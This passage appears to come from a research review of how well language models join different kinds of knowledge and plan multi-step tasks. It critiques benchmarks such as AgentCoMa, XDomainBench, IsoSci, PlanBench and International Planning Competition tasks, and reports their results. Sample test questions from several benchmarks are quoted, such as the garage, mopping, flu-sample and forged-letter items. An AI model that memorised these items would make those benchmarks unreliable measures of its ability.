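| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | Last word of the first line, then the line break in later layers | Not tested | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B | Last word of the first line | Not tested | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3-14B | End of the first line | Little sign of it | Hanna and Ameisen |
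| Gemma-2-2B (one poem) | Just before the rhyme | No | Nainani and colleagues |

### From one line of verse to a long plan

None of these studies examines a plan with many steps, or one that joins facts from distant fields. Their results may understate what current models do, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old and the other models are mostly small. Hanna and Ameisen point out that pretraining penalizes poor planning only slightly, because the model always sees the correct next word, even if its own choice would have been wrong. A model trained with rewards for its own finished answers has to continue from its early mistakes, which may push it harder towards planning. Reasoning models now get a lot of this training.

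Tracing a longer plan would also require different methods, because most of these studies explain why a model wrote one particular word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as making a certain recommendation, and tracing back to its causes, but few researchers have tried this. When a model writes out its steps, researchers would have to follow the plan through the text as well as through the model's layers.

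The swap of Texas for California suggests how researchers could get good evidence. While a model plans the violin's journey, they could replace its internal representation of the departure date, 27 March, with 20 March. If the model counts back from the departure, its deadline for the permit application should move from 25 to 18 February. If the deadline stays the same, the model probably got it some other way, perhaps from a remembered checklist. Even if the deadline moves, the model may have read about the link between departure and permit in training rather than worked it out for itself. Researchers would need to control or search the training text to find out.

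## Does mixing different kinds of knowledge make joining harder?

Planning the violin's journey takes arithmetic as well as knowledge about permits and wood. Most questions covered so far join two facts of the same kind, such as a person's birthplace and a country's capital. A model could do well on those and still struggle when the steps require different kinds of knowledge. Several benchmarks from 2026 are relevant, though the way researchers wrote and scored the questions explains some of the results.

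### Counting what goes in the cabinet

Each of the 260 questions in AgentCoMa, the benchmark by Alazraki and colleagues, joins one everyday judgement to one arithmetic operation. Experts wrote the questions by hand to cover five settings, including housework, online shopping and travel. In one question, the model has to tidy a garage that contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. All electrical items must go in a weatherproof cabinet, and the model has to work out how many items that is. The drill, extension cords and leaf blower are electrical, so the answer is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

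The models also answered each step separately.

| Version | What the model has to work out | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | How many items go in the cabinet, if all electrical items must | 5 |
| Judgement only | Which items go in, with no quantities given | Drill, cords and leaf blower |
| Arithmetic only | How many items go in, if the drill, cords and leaf blower must | 5 |

The researchers tested 61 models on 180 of the questions and chose 16 as representative. They also recruited 45 people with at least a high-school education, who worked without calculators.

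| Who answered | Both parts right | Joined question right | Subtraction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models, average | 80% | 51% | 29 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the 16 | 90.0% | 73.3% | 17 points |
| Non-expert people | 78.9% | 82.8% | −4 points |

Different people answered the parts and the joined version of each question, which may be why people scored slightly lower on the parts than on the joined version. Special training for reasoning did not narrow the models' gap, which averaged 27 points for ordinary chat models and 32 points for models trained with rewards. Khandelwal and Pavlick, by contrast, found that reasoning models had smaller gaps on factual questions. A limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have hurt some reasoning models, which tend to write at length.

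The gap nearly disappeared when both steps were of the same kind, as on Bamboogle. It averaged less than 1 point on MultiArith, a set of two-step arithmetic problems. But in 74% of the failures on AgentCoMa's joined questions, the model had got both parts right. That gives a conditional gap of roughly 45%, compared with 17% for Bamboogle.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because models may have trained on the questions in MultiArith (2015) and Bamboogle (2022), which would hide any trouble with joining. A better comparison would use new questions in the same household and travel settings that require two judgements or two sums.

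### Searching for the cause

A joined question contains numbers that are irrelevant to the judgement and might distract a model. To test this, Alazraki and colleagues added the numbers to the judgement-only questions. Average accuracy fell from 88% to 81%, so distraction could account for about a quarter of the gap.

They also estimated how familiar each kind of question was to the models. Their method averages the scores of the tokens in a text that a model predicts least well, so a low average suggests that the model's training data contained little similar text. Joined questions scored lower than either step alone. This supports the idea that such mixtures are rare in training data, but it does not establish that unfamiliarity caused the failures.

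In two small models, the researchers then identified the neurons (single units in the network) that contributed most to the correct answer.

| Overlap in neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | GeneralReasoner 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Joined question and arithmetic | 39% | 54% |
| Joined question and judgement | 3% | 10% |
| Judgement and arithmetic | 3% | 9% |

Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the models treat the joined question as pure arithmetic and don't use the neurons needed for everyday judgement. The design of the questions offers a simpler explanation. The joined and arithmetic versions share almost all their wording and have the same answer, such as 5 in the garage example, while the judgement version has an answer in words. Because the method looks for neurons that support the correct answer, it would probably find more neurons shared by the two numerical versions even in a model that joined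 the steps perfectly. Comparing joined questions that a model got right with those it got wrong would be a better test.

Llama 3.1 8B also gave less weight to the text of the question when it answered joined questions (70.8%) than when it answered the separate steps (71.5% and 72.2%). The difference was statistically significant but tiny.

### Noticing a step and carrying it out

A model may fail a joined question because it never identifies one of the steps it needs. To do so, it must recognise, without a prompt, that some piece of knowledge is relevant to the task. A model can be good at this but poor at carrying out the step correctly, or the reverse. AgentCoMa's separate questions mostly test whether a model can carry out the steps.

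One question asks how much floor area can be mopped in two rooms "where possible". The kitchen has a tiled floor of 3.5 by 4 metres, and the bedroom has a carpet of 4.5 by 5 metres. The right answer is 14 square metres, but a model that misses the fact that carpet can't be mopped will add both areas and answer 36.5. The judgement-only version asks which floors can be mopped, which strongly hints that the carpet matters.

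With the numbers added, the judgement-only version differs from the joined one only in its final sentence. Models averaged 81% on these judgement-only questions and 51% on the joined ones. They got 90% of the sums right, so arithmetic mistakes cannot explain the whole difference. Part of it may come from models failing to notice that a judgement is needed when the question does not ask for one.

Some joined questions give the model more help than others. The garage question states the rule about electrical items. Another question describes a laboratory that can prepare 140 viral or 200 bacterial samples a day, and asks how long it took to prepare 4,200 samples for testing a flu vaccine. The two rates hint that the model has to choose between them, but it must already know that flu is a virus. Using the viral rate gives the correct answer of 30 days, instead of the 21 days that the bacterial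 rate would give.

Alazraki and colleagues also wrote 30 questions in which the arithmetic comes first, and some of these contain even fewer hints. In one, two asteroids are heading for the place where Earth is now. One will arrive in 365 days and the other in 200, and the model has to choose which is likely to hit Earth. The answer is the one arriving in 365 days, because Earth will be back in roughly the same place after a year, but the question contains no mention of Earth's orbit. In this small set, Llama 3.1 8B got 77% of the arithmetic steps, 70% of the judgements and 37% of the joined questions right.

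Other evidence suggests that the gap isn't only due to models failing to notice that a judgement is needed. Every prompt showed the models two worked examples in which an everyday judgement came before the sum. The gap also stayed at 27 points with self-ask prompting, where the examples showed the model how to ask itself about the judgement. A model could still have asked itself the wrong question.

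In one failure that the researchers print in full, Llama 3.3 70B included the necessary step but got it wrong. The task was to award a medal for each sporting event with at least 20 active athletes. When asked only about the number of athletes, the model correctly answered that a basketball match has 10 players. In the joined question, it treated each basketball session as several matches and so awarded four medals too many.

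Sorting the failed answers by cause would show how often each kind of failure occurs. Some causes can already be inferred from the wrong number. For example, an answer of 36.5 square metres almost certainly means that the model ignored the carpet.

### A ZIP code on an old letter

*GIM* (Grounded Integration Measure; Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) uses 820 problems to test how well models combine several kinds of thinking. The problems rely mostly on widely available knowledge, and noticing is the main difficulty in some of them. None of the problems was public before the researchers tested their models.

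In one example, a historian presents a letter dated 4 October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States didn't introduce ZIP codes until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. The reasoning is easy once someone thinks to check the ZIP code, but nothing in the request suggests checking it.

Another problem changes the old puzzle about taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The new version has a 60 kg passenger, a 70 kg raft and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift when held, and a model that repeats the usual solution will get it wrong.

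Patel and colleagues combine results from all the problems into one ability score for each model, using this formula:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*) + *γ* + random error

Here *p* is the model's score on a problem, *θ* is its ability and *b* is the problem's difficulty. The value *a* measures how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones, and *γ* corrects for how lenient the grader is. If *a* is 1, a one-unit increase in ability raises a model's expected score on a problem from 50% to 73%.

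Written reasoning made a large difference. Google's Gemma 4 31B had an ability of 0.17 with a medium amount of reasoning and −0.85 with reasoning switched off. The researchers also tested people who could use AI models and other tools. The 15 best participants scored 1.73, above every model working alone, while the average participant scored 0.13. This human test was a pilot with about 15 minutes per problem, and it did not establish whether the best participants supplied missing ideas or just picked the best AI answers.

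The single score does not separate noticing from other skills. Patel and colleagues also calculated ability scores for particular types of problem, but these were usually close to the overall score, probably because each problem requires several skills. The problems also have no separate questions for their parts, so if a model misses the forged letter, we can't tell whether it failed to check the ZIP code or had not learned when ZIP codes began.

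### How large is the gap in stronger models?

AgentCoMa's results come mostly from open-weight models, and all the models predate 2026. Alazraki and colleagues tested a few closed models from OpenAI and Google but did not report how often each one got both steps of a question right. We can still work out a range from the scores on the separate steps. If a model got 88% of the judgements and 88% of the sums right, it got both right on 76% to 88% of the questions.

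| Model | Judgement right | Arithmetic right | Joined question right | Possible subtraction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 76% | 68% | −20 to 4 points |
| o3-mini | 88% | 88% | 72% | 4 to 16 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 94% | 71% | 15 to 21 points |

GPT-4o may therefore have had no gap, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had one almost as large as Llama 3.3 70B's. The OpenAI models answered only 60 questions, so a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 11 points. None of these figures is a reliable guide to current models.

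In a side experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write more examples like the one about mopping, but its questions kept giving away the judgement they were meant to test. For example, a question about how long the ironing will take states that wool sweaters "shouldn't be ironed", which leaves only the arithmetic. Anyone who uses a language model to write such tests therefore has to check that the questions still leave something for the tested model to notice.

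### From one field to four

XDomainBench, by Gong and colleagues, tests whether the number of fields matters. It has 8,598 sessions in 20 fields, and each session is a series of about six related questions. A session involves one to four fields, and this number is called its composition order. The prompts list the fields, so a model does not have to identify which ones are relevant.

Gong and colleagues describe a collapse in reasoning that accelerates as they add fields. Their results depend on which measure one uses.

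| Measure | One field | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session success, six large models | 38.7% | 28.1% | 26.7% | 27.1% |
| Word recall, six large models | 28.8% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy according to AI graders, all models | 37.1% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 26.8% |

These large models include GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Their session success falls by 11.6 points in total, with 10.6 of those lost when the second field is added. Word recall does fall slightly faster with each added field, but AI-graded accuracy falls more slowly at the end.

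A difference in how the researchers built the sessions could explain the sudden drop at two fields. One-field sessions open with questions from existing collections, mostly public ones such as TriviaQA, which the models may have seen in training. A language model wrote new opening questions for the sessions that combine fields. The source of the questions therefore changes between one field and two, but stays the same when a session includes a third or fourth.

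The researchers tried to isolate the effect of combining fields by looking only at the first question of each session. They compared a model's word recall on the combined question with its average recall on the single-field questions used to make it. Recall fell from 19.6% to 16.3% when two fields were combined and from 19.9% to 14.7% when four were. This comparison has the same weakness. The fall is also not a compositionality gap, because answering the combined question does not necessarily require the answers to the original ones.

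Combining fields raised recall for 6 of the 24 pairs, including biology and medicine, where it rose from 34% to 49%. The researchers had chosen fields with similar questions, so the results do not show what happens when the fields are very different.

### A scoring rule that rewards matching words

Some of the scores in XDomainBench seem unlikely to reflect the models' abilities. On four-field sessions, GPT-5.2 succeeded 26.9% of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller and older model, succeeded 29.9% of the time. Mixtral 8x7B, released in 2023, reached 49.4%.

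For most questions, the score depends on how many words the model's answer shares with a reference answer:

recall = (words in the reference answer that the model also used) ÷ (words in the reference answer)

A session succeeds if recall averages at least 50% over its questions. If the reference answer is "heart attack", a model that answers "myocardial infarction" scores zero, though the terms mean the same thing. It would get full marks for listing ten possible diagnoses, including "heart attack". The researchers stored three reference answers for each question and counted the best match, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

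Two other results suggest further faults. Average recall in mathematics sessions was only 7%, even though most of the source problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems. The prompts required a final answer without intermediate steps, which probably hurt models that do not reason before replying. On four-field multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 15.2%, below the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. Difficulty alone should not push accuracy much below chance, so wrong answer keys or badly formatted replies may be partly responsible. Three language models chose the answer keys by majority vote.

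Gong and colleagues checked their results by having AI models judge whether each answer was right. The scores were higher than with word matching but still fell as the number of fields grew, so word matching alone does not explain the decline. But using AI graders would not remove the effect of switching to new questions, and some of the reference answers they relied on may be wrong.

### The same steps in a different science

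In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) ask whether reasoning modes improve a model's reasoning or mainly help it recall knowledge. They built 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The two problems in each pair come from different sciences but should require the same steps.

In one pair, the model has to find the pressure of a gas and the acidity of a solution. For 2.0 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in 49.2 litres, the pressure is *nRT*/*V* = (2.0 × 0.0821 × 300) ÷ 49.2, or about 1 atmosphere. For a weak acid with a concentration of 0.10 and an acid constant of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, the pH is −log√(*K*ₐ*C*), or about 2.9. In both cases, the model recalls a formula, puts in the numbers and calculates.

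The researchers used these pairs to compare five reasoning models or modes with standard counterparts.

| Reasoning version | Standard version | Gains on one problem only | Gains on both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 17 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on | Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning off | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 |
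| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 |
| All five | | 63 | 6 |

A gain is a problem that the reasoning version solved and the standard version did not. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that better reasoning should help with both problems in a pair, because both require the same steps. But in 63 of the 69 pairs with a gain (91%), the reasoning version gained on only one problem. They classify these gains as dependent on knowledge and conclude that reasoning modes mostly help models retrieve facts on short problems like these.

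The 91% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because random changes would produce a similar one. There were 75 gains in all, counting both problems in the six pairs with two gains. If each model's gains had fallen at random among the 288 problems, only about two pairs would have had two gains, and the figure would have been about 97%. The higher actual number of such pairs is, if anything, a hint that some of the improvement carried over from one science to another.

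Much of the change may have been random. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed with reasoning off, but missed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. The researchers also excluded 23% of responses across IsoSci and three other benchmarks, mostly because the answers exceeded the length limit.

Some of the pairs do not match as intended. One physics problem gives the diameters of a pipe at two points and asks how fast the liquid flows at the second, so the model has to square the ratio of the diameters. The paired chemistry problem gives areas, so it needs no squaring. Another pair asks for the probability that a sample average falls within a certain range. Both versions use the same statistical theorem. The correct answer to the chemistry version is about 0.88, but its key gives 0.6247, the answer to the physics version. A model that solved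 both would get credit for only one, which would make a gain in reasoning look like a gain in knowledge.

Even if its pairs were perfect, IsoSci would test whether a model can transfer a procedure from one science to another, which is close to filling in a remembered template. Each problem stays within one science, so a model could solve all 288 without joining two fields. A question that required joining fields might give the amount of carbon dioxide in a sealed bottle and ask for the pH of the water below it. The model would have to calculate the gas pressure, then use it to find how much gas dissolves and how acidic the water becomes.

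## Can models solve planning problems they have not seen?

To get the violin to Oslo, a planner has to know that it needs a permit and time to acclimatise, and also has to make the steps fit together. Formal planning problems test only whether the steps fit together. Researchers state every rule exactly, so they can generate any number of new problems and have a computer check each step of every answer.

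### A parcel from Paris to London

A formal planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. For example, in the initial state a truck and a parcel might both be in Paris, and the goal might be to have the parcel in London. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false.

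| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel in Paris | The truck and the parcel are in Paris | The parcel is in the truck | The parcel is in Paris |
| Drive from Paris to London | The truck is in Paris, and a road connects the cities | The truck is in London | The truck is in Paris |
| Unload the parcel in London | The parcel is in the truck, and the truck is in London | The parcel is in London | The parcel is in the truck |

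A validator is a program that checks a plan by simulating it. It starts from the initial state and takes the actions in order. An action *a* is possible in state *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions, and the new state is then

*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

Here add(*a*) is the set of facts that the action makes true and del(*a*) is the set that it makes false. The plan is valid if every action is possible when it is taken and the goal is true at the end. If a model's plan is to drive to London and load the parcel there, the validator rejects the second step, because the parcel is still in Paris.

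Checking a plan is easy, but finding one can be very hard. If a problem has *n* facts that can each be true or false, there are up to 2ⁿ states, so 30 facts allow more than a billion. Programs called classical planners search these states, using estimates of the distance to the goal to decide where to look first.

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the planning domain, which is the set of rules, and another describes the particular task, with its objects, initial state and goal. The drive action could look like this:

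```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?truck ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (at ?truck ?to) (not (at ?truck ?from))))
```

A classical planner does not use the meanings of words like "truck" or "road", so it would find the same plan if every name were a random string.

### Blocksworld and the case for retrieval

Kambhampati's group used this property to test language models. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) included 600 problems from Blocksworld, a planning domain in which a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The prompt gave the rules in English and one solved example. GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 206 problems (34%), and an older version of GPT-3 for 41 (7%).

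Another of their tests repeated the solved example but listed its goals in a different order, so a model only had to copy the plan. GPT-4 got 77% of these right and the GPT-3 model got 78%, so GPT-4's large advantage disappeared when copying was enough. Both models still failed on more than a fifth of the problems.

PlanBench also includes obfuscated versions of its problems, which use misleading words (as in Mystery Blocksworld) or random strings for names. Kambhampati inferred from GPT-4's sharp drop in performance on renamed puzzles that it relies on approximate retrieval, which means adapting plans from its training text without checking that the steps work together. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues proposed having language models suggest plans and separate software verify them.

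A drop in accuracy after renaming does not prove retrieval. People would probably make more mistakes too if the truck, the road and the parcel had random names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 92% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 18% of renamed ones. The reasoning model QwQ-32B did well on both, but its successful answers to renamed puzzles typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for ordinary ones. Part of the difficulty may therefore be working out what the names mean, which a model can do if it can write enough tokens.

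*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) compares ordinary and renamed puzzles but limits each answer to 2,048 tokens, which would cut QwQ-32B off long before it finished.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Output limits were also central to a dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on gradually larger versions of four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

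In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the largest puzzles needed more text than a model could produce. Moving 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at 10 tokens per move, but some of the models were limited to 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one in most attempts, though the trial was small.

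This does not explain the failures at 8 disks, which need only 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests models cut long answers short before they reach the limit. But in the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first illegal move with 8 disks typically came around move 40, so the models were making mistakes rather than stopping early. A correct program is also weak evidence of planning, because the solution is a standard programming exercise that models have probably seen many times.

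Each move seems to have been harder to get right in the larger puzzles, since a constant rate of random errors doesn't fit the results well either. A first mistake at around move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at that size.

Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The Apple researchers had included unsolvable versions, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and had counted every answer as a failure. They later removed these versions but pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Software can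 prove that a planning problem has no solution, as *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) notes, so researchers can screen out impossible problems before a test.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. A boat that holds four can repeatedly take two pairs over and bring one back, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

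Gemini failed the Tower of Hanoi at around 8 disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. Another follow-up, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), reported that no answer reached the 30,000-token limit on puzzles of up to 8 disks. Models of that period therefore had difficulty following a long, exact procedure, even when output limits did not constrain them.

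Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about 4 in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that recall may explain the difference, because larger examples of River Crossing are rare on the web and models may have seen few of them in training.

### 360 new tasks

Later models did far better on a much broader test. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp generated 45 new tasks for each of eight planning domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where researchers compare classical planners. The tasks include running an elevator, coordinating planetary rovers and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Many are very large. For example, the Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench.

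Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other planning domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. VAL, a widely used validator, checked the plans. The classical planners had up to 30 minutes for each task.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
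| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for the elevator task. The collapse that the Apple researchers found was therefore not a general limit on plan length, although these tasks did not include the Tower of Hanoi.

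Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow win over the best classical planner depends on the choice of planning domains.

| Planning domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Did Gemini recognise the renamed version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
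| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (coordinating rovers) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

The model's largest leads were in Childsnack and Spanner, where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times. Without those two, the classical planner would lead by 181 to 156. Classical planners also need far less computing power. They typically solve a task in seconds on one ordinary processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips.

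### Did Gemini recognise the puzzles?

The tasks were new, so a model could not have memorised their plans, but it could have learned how to solve that kind of task and might have recognised the kind even with random names. Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini's written reasoning that it had often recognised four of the eight planning domains. For example, it identified Sokoban from the way objects moved around a grid.

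After the renaming, Gemini solved 7 fewer tasks in the four puzzles it never identified (down from 141, with losses of 4, 1, 1 and 1) and 7 fewer in the four it did identify (down from 104). If its success with random names had depended on recognising familiar puzzles, the losses should have been much larger in the four it never identified.

The check is limited because Gemini may have recognised more than it wrote down, and because a difference of a few tasks can be chance when each task is attempted only once. Gemini 3 Pro even solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

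*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the drop after renaming as confirmation that models rely on knowledge of the world rather than symbolic search. That interpretation fits DeepSeek-R1, which solved 41% fewer tasks after renaming, much better than it fits Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 6% fewer. Ordinary names clearly help, but Gemini solved nearly as many tasks without them.

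It is harder to say how much of this planning is new. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. Applying that method to 400 new blocks is close to filling in a remembered template. The renamed tasks that Gemini did not recognise are better evidence of planning from the rules, because it could not use a familiar name to recall a method.

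### Finding the shortest plan

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They left out optimal planning, which requires the shortest possible plan, and say that classical planners still have a clear advantage there.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found an exception in a restricted version of Blocksworld. The task is to build one tower from blocks that lie in separate stacks. Removing each block on top of a needed one takes two actions, and so does adding each needed block after the first. If *T* is the set of needed blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, the shortest plan has

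Σ 2 × depth(*b*) + 2(|*T*| − 1)

actions, where the sum covers every block in *T*. For two needed blocks with 3 and 2 blocks on top of them, this gives 12.

Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some tasks that required more than 100 blocks, while LAMA, a popular classical planner, began to have difficulty at about 25. The model also found shortest plans when the researchers rewrote the tasks as abstract graph problems with no mention of blocks or tables, though it began to fail at a smaller size.

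In Bohnet and colleagues' results, Gemini solved about 58% of these tasks but found an optimal plan for only 21%. Most of its valid plans were therefore longer than necessary, although the paper describes them as consistently optimal. When two needed blocks shared a stack, Gemini still solved about 58%, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. A model can clear each stack separately in the simpler tasks, but doing so wastes moves when one part of the job affects another, as the wood's need to acclimatise affects the date for the permit.

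*LeanPlan* (2026) uses a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to help a classical planner find shortest plans. The model writes heuristics, which are formulas that estimate how many steps remain from a given state, and a proof that each heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates. In the delivery example, "one step for each parcel that has not arrived" is admissible because every such parcel needs at least one unloading. With an admissible heuristic, a suitable search method can guarantee a shortest plan. The researchers used 13 planning domains, including three that they had not published before the experiments, so the model could not have seen those three in public training data. Because the classical planner does the searching, the study doesn't measure how well the model could plan alone.

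### The separate steps inside planning

A valid plan does not show which parts of planning a model can do reliably. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests these parts separately, using 1,040 questions of eight kinds across 13 planning domains. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models, with some examples from the delivery problem.

| Question | o1-preview | GPT OSS 120B |
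|---|---|---|
| What changes after an action, such as loading the parcel? | 89% | 79% |
| Which action brings the goal one step closer? | 80% | 78% |
| Which fact can never become true? | 66% | 68% |
| What must happen in every valid plan, such as the parcel being in the truck? | 56% | 49% |
| Which steps of this plan are unnecessary? | 46% | 5% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 44% | 0% |
| Which step of this faulty plan is the first that cannot happen? | 26% | 70% |
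| Which action can never become possible? | 12% | 13% |

Kokel and colleagues conclude that even the best models are still very far from planning reliably. GPT-5 and Gemini have produced long valid plans, but they are newer models, and the two tests require different things. A model listing the possible actions must name every one and include none that are impossible, while a model writing a single plan needs only one good action at each step. GPT OSS 120B never gave a complete and correct list, yet it chose a good next action 78% of the time.

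The tight output limits may also have lowered the scores. Most models could write only 1,000 tokens, and the GPT OSS models 4,000. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used more than 65,000. Some errors were small. When o1-preview named the wrong step in a faulty plan, it was off by one step 86% of the time.

The poor results on the question about actions that can never become possible are harder to dismiss. Most of o1-preview's few correct answers were either that no such action exists or that a block cannot go on top of itself. To answer the question in general, a model has to show that no sequence of actions could make all of an action's preconditions true at the same time. This ability matters when a planner has to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing.

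### When the model has to write the rules

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the rules. *ALPSBench* (Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could write the rules themselves. It used 24 new planning domains, each described in plain language, including the facts that could be true or false. The models had to write the preconditions and effects of every action in PDDL.

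On the 16 easier planning domains, the models almost always wrote files that a computer could read. To test whether the rules in these files were right, the researchers generated up to 100 plans for each of two problems with the model's rules and with the correct ones. They then checked whether each set of plans also worked under the other rules. GPT-5-mini did best, with rules that passed this check in 5 of the 16 domains. It got this result when the description gave only the names of the actions and objects, so it must have used general knowledge to work out what an action such as lighting a fire requires.

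On the 8 hardest, the most common fault was that the rules allowed too much, usually because the model had left out a precondition. Models were also worse at detecting omissions than additions. When asked whether a particular kind of error was present, they were right 70.5% of the time for missing conditions or effects and 83% for added ones.

These results probably understate what current models can do. The strongest models tested were small or older ones, such as GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, and their answers had to be fairly short. A brief description can also allow several sensible versions of a rule, but only versions that behave like the official one count as correct.

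Missing preconditions are a serious fault because a validator that uses the same rules cannot find them. Suppose a model writes the rules for the violin's journey but omits the one that requires a permit before leaving home. A classical planner could then produce a plan in which the violin leaves before the permit arrives, and the validator would accept it.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured this problem in a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to turn plain-language tasks into PDDL. A planner could solve 70.8% of the model's outputs, but only 66.3% of all outputs were both solvable and faithful to the original request. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), which includes tests of GPT-5.5, also gives separate scores for whether the software accepts a problem and whether that problem matches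 the intended one.

### Every relevant rule is in the prompt

These tests cannot show whether a model can join knowledge from unrelated fields, because the prompt supplies every rule. A person turning the violin's journey into a PDDL task would have to write that leaving home requires a permit and that playing the concert requires two days in Oslo first. They would already have joined wildlife law to the physics of wood, and the model would only have to put the steps in order.

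Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems in which every action and object had a random name, so it did not need to know anything about trucks, elevators or rovers. Using random names is a good way to test planning from stated rules, but it also prevents the model from using its own knowledge.

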